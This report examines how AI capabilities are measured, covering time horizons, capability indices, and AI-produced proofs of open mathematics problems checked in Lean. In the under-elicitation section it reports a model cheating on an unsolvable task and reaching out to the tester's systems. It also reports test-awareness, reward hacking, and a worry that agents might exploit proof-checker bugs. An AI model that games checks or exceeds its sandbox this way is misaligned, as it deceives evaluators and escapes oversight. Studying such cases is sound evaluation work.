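Scoring rules do not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the right answer, which can show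 partial progress. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so this is evidence of a delayed start more than of a sudden leap.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes another exception, an artificial retrieval problem that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of its computation. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models trained in the same way from different random starting points can split into groups with and without an ability. A smoother scoring rule would not remove that divide. Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about most of the early examples, but their argument doesn't show that every ability will arrive smoothly.

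*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers, before claiming a jump, use a score that gives partial credit, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for changes inside the model that come before the visible improvement.

A jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice. A 50-step cyberattack fails even if only step 49 goes wrong, so the strict score is the right one for estimating the danger. In the table, raising accuracy per step from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from 8% to 61%. Evaluators who track individual steps have some warning of such a jump, but those who record only completed attacks may not. The calculation is only a rough guide, since real agents can notice and repair their mistakes.

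### Scores that are too low

Tests can also miss an ability that a model has, which is called under-elicitation. One cause is weak prompting. GPT-4.5, for example, passed the Turing test only with the persona prompt. Another cause is too little time. On five OWE-Bench tasks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher with the full time limit than with half of it. Giving agents web search, however, made no measurable difference, even when nearly all of them used it.

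Broken tasks can make success impossible, as SWE-bench's faulty tests did. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, to the point of running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. Equipment failures can also distort a score. In a different AISI test, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 11 runs when an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would have lowered its success rate to 92%.

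Evaluators can reduce these errors by trying several prompts, raising the budget until scores level off, and reading the records of failed runs as carefully as those of successful ones. A failure shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions, so these checks matter most when a low score would justify releasing a model without extra safeguards.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. This could mean that it noticed less often, or only that it wrote less about what it noticed.

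## Can progress be measured on a single scale?

Most benchmarks separate the best models for only a year or two before saturating, so no single one can show how fast AI has improved over many years. Researchers have built two kinds of scale that last longer. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A capability index is a single number for a model's ability, estimated statistically from its scores on many benchmarks. Both show rapid progress, but critics dispute how much of the pattern comes from the scales rather than the models.

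### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits quantities differing by multiples. For example, times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

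Staff then put the model in a scaffold and run it six times on each task, for roughly a thousand runs in total. Several reviewers decide how to rescore any runs that seem to involve reward hacking.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The difference between the two base-2 logarithms is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the difference is zero and *p* is 50%.

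Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and *b* is 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 32 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives *t* = *h* × 2^(−1.386/*b*), which is about 24 minutes for this model. Its 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because estimating a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

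### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, but its chance of success varies widely between tasks of that length. METR originally measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

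A long task must also be a connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the previous ones can understand.

An 8-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do an employee's day of work. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelance contractor who has never seen the code. An employee who knows the code could do the same work faster, so timing such employees would give the model a shorter horizon. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several factors of ten.

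### The trend from 2025 to November 2026

In METR's original data, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

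| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs from its results and refitting the curve. The intervals therefore reflect how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. They don't account for errors that every sample would share, such as human completion times that are all too long.

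The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones. But the choice of starting year matters more than the choice of suite:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
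|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with older results carried over | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new suite soon became too easy as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Intervals get this wide when a model solves nearly every task, because only a few long tasks are left to determine where the curve crosses 50%.

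Choices in the analysis affect the estimates for recent models more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing an article in The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human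 Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. That rate falls between version 1.1's figures for models from 2023 and from 2024, so the longer tasks showed no slowdown. This supports the trend better than another result from the saturated suite would have. METR first reported a doubling time of seven months, but some news reports, including Newsroom America's, give the original finding as four months, which hides how much the estimated rate has risen.

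### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the best-known capability index. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, who give every model an ability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability is far below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, or close to the guessing rate on a multiple-choice test, and one whose ability is far above it scores close to 100%. In between, each benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores of about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks.

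The formula has the same shape as METR's, in which log₂ *h* is the ability and log₂ *t* is the difficulty. The important difference is that METR gets the difficulty from human working time, while Epoch AI infers it from how well models do.

This lets Epoch AI compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose one model scores 88% on an easy exam and 50% on a hard one, and both exams have a slope of 1. By the formula, the hard exam is 2 units more difficult. A second model has taken only the easy exam and scored 50%, so its ability equals that exam's difficulty. A third has taken only the hard exam and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the hard exam's difficulty. The third model is therefore 3 units ahead of the second.

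The scale's zero point and unit are both arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Leading models gained about 0.6 units a year on the scale Ho and colleagues used, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's public index uses much larger numbers. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Calling Astra 1% more capable than Fable would be meaningless, because a score of zero on the index does not mean zero ability.

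A gain in units multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark. If the benchmark has a slope of 1, a gain of 0.6 units multiplies the odds by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. That would raise a score of 50% to 65%, or 90% to 94%. The gain doesn't directly measure how much more useful or dangerous the model has become.

A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that Astra scores a record 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics, but 164 on one limited to software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks, and including more programming tests could put Fable first.

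Ho and colleagues hope the index can give early warning if AI starts to speed up its own development. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. They acknowledge that their simulations had a single, sudden change of pace, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual and harder to detect.

Other organisations have made their own indices. The November update includes one from METR, called MCI. Anthropic's is called AECI, and METR estimated that the company's progress on it had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

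### Few long tasks and guessed human times

A time horizon can depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reports that there were only six tasks of 2 to 4 hours, that most were cybersecurity contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six. A developer could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it much better at ordinary software work.

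METR's larger suite reduced this problem but left another. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the longest part of the scale depends mostly on estimates of how long people would take.

Even the measured times have opposing biases. METR thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would need, because the people it hires lack the background that someone doing the job would have. But METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who failed might have needed much longer to succeed.

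*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much these uncertainties matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

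The doubling time is more robust because an error that changes every task's length by the same factor cancels out. If people need twice as long as METR estimates for every task, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

An error in METR's task times that grows with task length would distort the measured doubling time. Suppose the times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks, which really take eight hours. When models progress from the first group to the second, their horizon will appear to have doubled four times when it has doubled only three times, and a true doubling time of 16 weeks will appear to be 12. METR's times for harder tasks could instead be too short if its stronger participants attempted them, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In that case, the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

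A claim that time horizons have doubled every few months is better supported than a claim that a particular model has a 12-hour horizon. But most of the evidence for recent growth comes from long tasks, where errors in the human completion times are hardest to rule out.

### Clean tasks and automatic grading

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Much real work has none of these features. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

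In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this gap makes the charts badly misleading. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with data OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make that figure about 12 minutes.

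Part of this gap could come from the method. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a different scale, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, as Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks that staff give an agent were impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. For the model with a 2-hour horizon in the earlier example, this would cut the 80% horizon from 24 minutes to 5. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

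Impossible tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because other evidence also suggests one. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original suite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. A horizon of a week on METR's tasks is therefore poor evidence that someone can hand a model a week of ordinary work.

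Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If real work lagged behind the benchmarks by a constant factor, models would reach any given level of real work later than the chart implied, but the chart would still show how fast they were improving. A widening gap would be more serious because the chart would overstate that speed as well. A few months of data from one company cannot settle which is true, especially at 80% reliability, where small changes in the tasks have large effects.

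The Epoch index cannot settle the question either, because it may share the same artefact. Both scales rely heavily on programming and other problems whose answers software can check. Developers can train models directly on such problems, which is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction. This training could raise a model's time horizon and index score together, even if its other abilities improved much less. The two scales are therefore less independent than they seem, and their agreement is weaker evidence of general progress.

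The same concern applies to evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures, including its index, around the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which is some evidence that the effect isn't confined to one field, but it doesn't show that messy work improves at the same rate.

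### Are the units equal?

On a chart of time horizons, every doubling counts as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems. Fithian used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for a model varies with the time it takes a human, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of that time. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

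Tasks of 30 minutes were therefore hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute ones. Once a model could do the shorter tasks, a small improvement let it do the longer ones too, and its horizon rose sharply. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version of the horizon also predicted models' results better than the standard version did.

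On version 1.1, GPT-4's horizon was 3.6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes, so leading models have crossed almost the whole flat stretch since 2023. Some of the rapid growth in their horizons was probably due to the scale.

The flat stretch cannot explain later growth, though. The horizon doubled 2.4 times in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which reached 320 minutes. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, all above the 30-minute mark. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on two models with wide confidence intervals, but it is close to the 3.6 months reported in November 2026.

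*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a broader objection, which also applies to the Epoch index. To say that AI is improving exponentially or has hit a wall, people need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Every measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, and the same gain in score may reflect more improvement in some parts of the range than in others.

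Whether progress is accelerating, steady or slowing down can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. Measured in hours, progress is accelerating, because the first gain is 3 hours and the next is 12. Measured in doublings, it is steady at two a year. If 16-hour tasks turn out to be only slightly harder for models than 4-hour ones, progress in ability is slowing down.

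Lewis's objection is strongest against claims about acceleration. The order of the three models is the same on every scale, and a doubling of the horizon has a practical meaning even if it isn't a fixed amount of ability, because someone deciding which programming tasks to give an agent wants to know how long those tasks can be. But whether progress has sped up depends on the spacing between models, which a different scale can change. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which requires progress at double the earlier rate, therefore depends on the scale the company chooses.

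Benchmark scores partly constrain the spacing of the Epoch index, since one set of abilities has to fit scores on about 40 benchmarks. If the spacing were badly wrong, the formula would predict some of those scores poorly. Even a perfect fit would not show that a step from 160 to 162 matters as much in the world as one from 164 to 166.

Researchers can also convert ability into computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. A sixfold reduction means the same for weak models and strong ones, which avoids part of Lewis's objection. But this scale measures how much computing power developers need to produce an ability, not what people can do with it.

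### When models exceed people

Time horizons become harder to measure as they grow. To time five people on each of 20 month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 100 months of skilled work, and some participants would fail. Models might improve several times before METR finished. Estimating the times instead would be cheaper but would increase the errors that already affect the longest tasks.

Some tasks have no human completion time. No person could play chess as well as AlphaZero, however many hours they had. A time horizon can therefore show that a model is completing longer tasks that people can also do, but not how far it exceeds the best of them. The measure could lose its meaning earlier if a model became about as likely to finish a year-long task as a day-long one. The curve of success rate against task length would then be almost flat, and it could cross 50% at any length or never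 cross it.

An index doesn't require data on how long tasks take people, but it still needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail. In Epoch AI's formula, no finite ability gives a score of exactly 100%, so a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would have no definite place on the scale. Someone also has to be able to tell whether an answer is right. Chess programs surpassed people long ago, but their developers can still rank them by playing them against each other, because the rules determine who has won. Comparing two models' plans for a research programme, however, might take years.

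## What do solved open problems in mathematics show?

An open problem is a question that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. Solving one is a strong test of a language model because, if the problem really was open, the training data contained no solution for the model to recite. In October 2025 OpenAI embarrassed itself by failing to make sure of that condition.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

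Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Many readers took this to mean ten new proofs. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper containing a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature, so nobody had to check any new mathematics to discover the mistake. Weil deleted the post.

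GPT-5 had still done something useful. An old solution may use different terms from the problem, or appear as a remark in a paper about something else, so the searcher has to recognise that one statement implies another, not just match keywords. The episode was good evidence that GPT-5 could read mathematics, but not that it could produce new mathematics.

It also suggests that the best tests are open problems that thousands of specialists have worked on for a century, because they would almost certainly have noticed an existing solution. A forgotten solution can easily escape notice when only a handful of people have ever thought about the problem.

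Some later solutions to Erdős problems were original. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture that leading mathematicians had failed to prove. The proof used a method that no human had thought of, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have reproduced it from its training data.

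### The results of May to October 2026

During 2026, models moved on from Erdős's lesser-known problems to some of the most famous questions in mathematics.

| Date | Result | How the AI produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | An unreleased OpenAI model, during an evaluation |
| July | Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in about an hour |
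| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5, working alone |
| 8 September | Solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, in 88 hours |
| 6 October | Solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems | An unreleased OpenAI model, mostly from one prompt per result |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, working with a mathematician over several months |

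The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs, and a large square grid has nearly 2*n*. Erdős found grids with slightly more pairs. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement has many more than those grids, but OpenAI's model disproved this.

Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. The mathematician Will Sawin received it by email on a Friday night, spent the weekend on it, and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving the result, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*. Experts could therefore read the argument and build on it within days.

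The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. One such map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much the map stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map undoes it by turning (*u*, *v*) into (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions.

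Such a counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

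Mathematicians disagreed about how impressive this was. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, Andrew Blumberg says the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because machines can check far more polynomials than people can. But Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thought brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Simple arithmetic supports Tao. Three polynomials in three variables, with no term above the fifth degree, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ possible maps, far too many to check one by one, so Fable must have had some way to narrow the search. Blumberg's distinction between a counterexample and a proof is a stronger argument, since a counterexample need not come with any general theory.

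According to the cycle double cover conjecture, if a network of points joined by lines stays connected when any one line is removed, some collection of loops together passes along every line exactly twice. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that someone told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to spend at least eight hours on the 50-year-old problem, and that it returned a proof after one hour. Because the model was public, other people could try similar prompts.

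At the end of July OpenAI published ten more results. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each solved or substantially advanced a long-standing problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost less than $2,000 at public prices, but that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it spent that much on without success. If it tried 20 problems in total, including these ten, each success cost up to $4,000. If it tried 1,000, each success cost up to $200,000 and the model failed on 99% of the problems.

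### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system found that a smooth flow can break down in one version of the problem.

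The system needed an enormous amount of computing. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account, in which about 10,000 agents worked at once in the successful group. Over 88 hours, that comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Different groups explored different variants of the problem, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed insights between them. A result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, fed back into the search. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

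Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted about his own work with Alpöge on the problem. Their work built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Shepherd reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex, and that Buckmaster questioned whether those private sessions had informed OpenAI's work.

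If they had, some of the important ideas came from two people whom OpenAI's account left out. The proof would be just as correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the agents could do alone. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

### How many problems did OpenAI solve in October?

On 6 October, after consulting an advisory group of mathematicians, OpenAI released hundreds of results in a public repository, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Reported totals differ widely because some count manuscripts and others count problems. The initial release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Later reports give 706 and 377, which are most likely revised counts of manuscripts and problems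 respectively. A headline about "706 results" therefore suggests almost twice as many solved problems as there were.

OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). It estimated that each took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Chen 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). That is a tiny fraction of the computing the Navier–Stokes solution required.

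OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Three out of 722 is an error rate of 0.4%, but that is a minimum, since nobody could have read the whole collection in a day. The release is strong evidence that the model could solve many open problems with little help, but the exact number depends on checks that were still incomplete in mid-November.

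### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which takes months for a long one and can miss mistakes. With Lean, a person or a model writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof from an unreliable language model, that proof is as trustworthy as one it accepts from a great mathematician.

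Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, uses the example that the square of an odd number is odd. The code first defines a number *n* as odd if there is a whole number *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1. The square of such a number is

(2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1.

To prove that the square is odd, the code has to supply the whole number that the definition requires, 2*k*² + 2*k*. The kernel then confirms the algebra. Long proofs consist of vast numbers of such steps, many of which reuse earlier theorems. Most Lean projects draw those theorems from Mathlib, a library that mathematicians have built together.

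Lean became routine for AI mathematics within a few months. When OpenAI released the unit distance disproof in May, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London asked whether a Lean version existed and was told no, he recalls in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In September, Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do the same job, said the result taught mathematicians nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. People had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were translating known mathematics into code, which they could not do for the Riemann hypothesis because it had no known proof.

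### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Here *s* is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum converges only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of *s*. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½.

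The zeros matter because they control how irregularly the primes are spread out. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and the standard formula's estimate is off by about 1,700. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is about 31,600 for a billion.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. According to Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

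### Four checks on the proof

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four and certified the proof as correct.

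Lean checks a proof of the statement as coded, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, a version of the Riemann hypothesis that doesn't exclude the trivial zeros is false. A subtler slip could produce a version that is true but easy to prove. Alpöge used a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts had examined carefully. According to that statement, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no proper value there, but Lean has to assign it one.

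When Lean compiles a project, it checks every file and reports any step that fails. Dozens of people compiled the project and got identical results. A project can compile even if its author assumed a claim without proving it, so Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the assumptions behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

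A file can contain a theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" that is actually a different statement, for instance because its author redefined the zeta function thousands of files earlier, by accident or on purpose. To rule this out, checkers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.

**No flaw in the checker.** Flaws in Lean were a real concern in 2026, because people were using AI to find them. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which gave a short, false proof that Lean accepted. Lean's developers fixed the bug. Some people worried that an AI agent might look for such a bug instead of writing a difficult proof, though Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being told to (*Riemann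 con leche*, 2026).

The Lean community addressed the concern by running the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so a bug in one would probably not appear in the others. Two of the checkers, including Breitner's con-leche, come with a proof that they never accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. The community also exported the proof as plain data before checking it, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

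These checks confirm that the Riemann hypothesis is proved. They are stronger than the checks on almost any human proof of comparable length. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a second Lean proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's 17 million. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. Most of the original proof was therefore unnecessary, and its length does not show how difficult the problem was.

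### What a Lean check leaves out

A Lean proof can be certain without anyone understanding it. Tao placed the Riemann proof at the least "digested" end of a scale that runs from arguments people can read to arguments that exist only as code. Rubinstein began a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from AI systems from three companies. After two days it had 265 pages and still relied on 13 claims it did not prove.

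A readable explanation can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. In a paper that Torres summarises, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof may be flawless, but that does not show the written proof is correct if the two use different arguments. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof.

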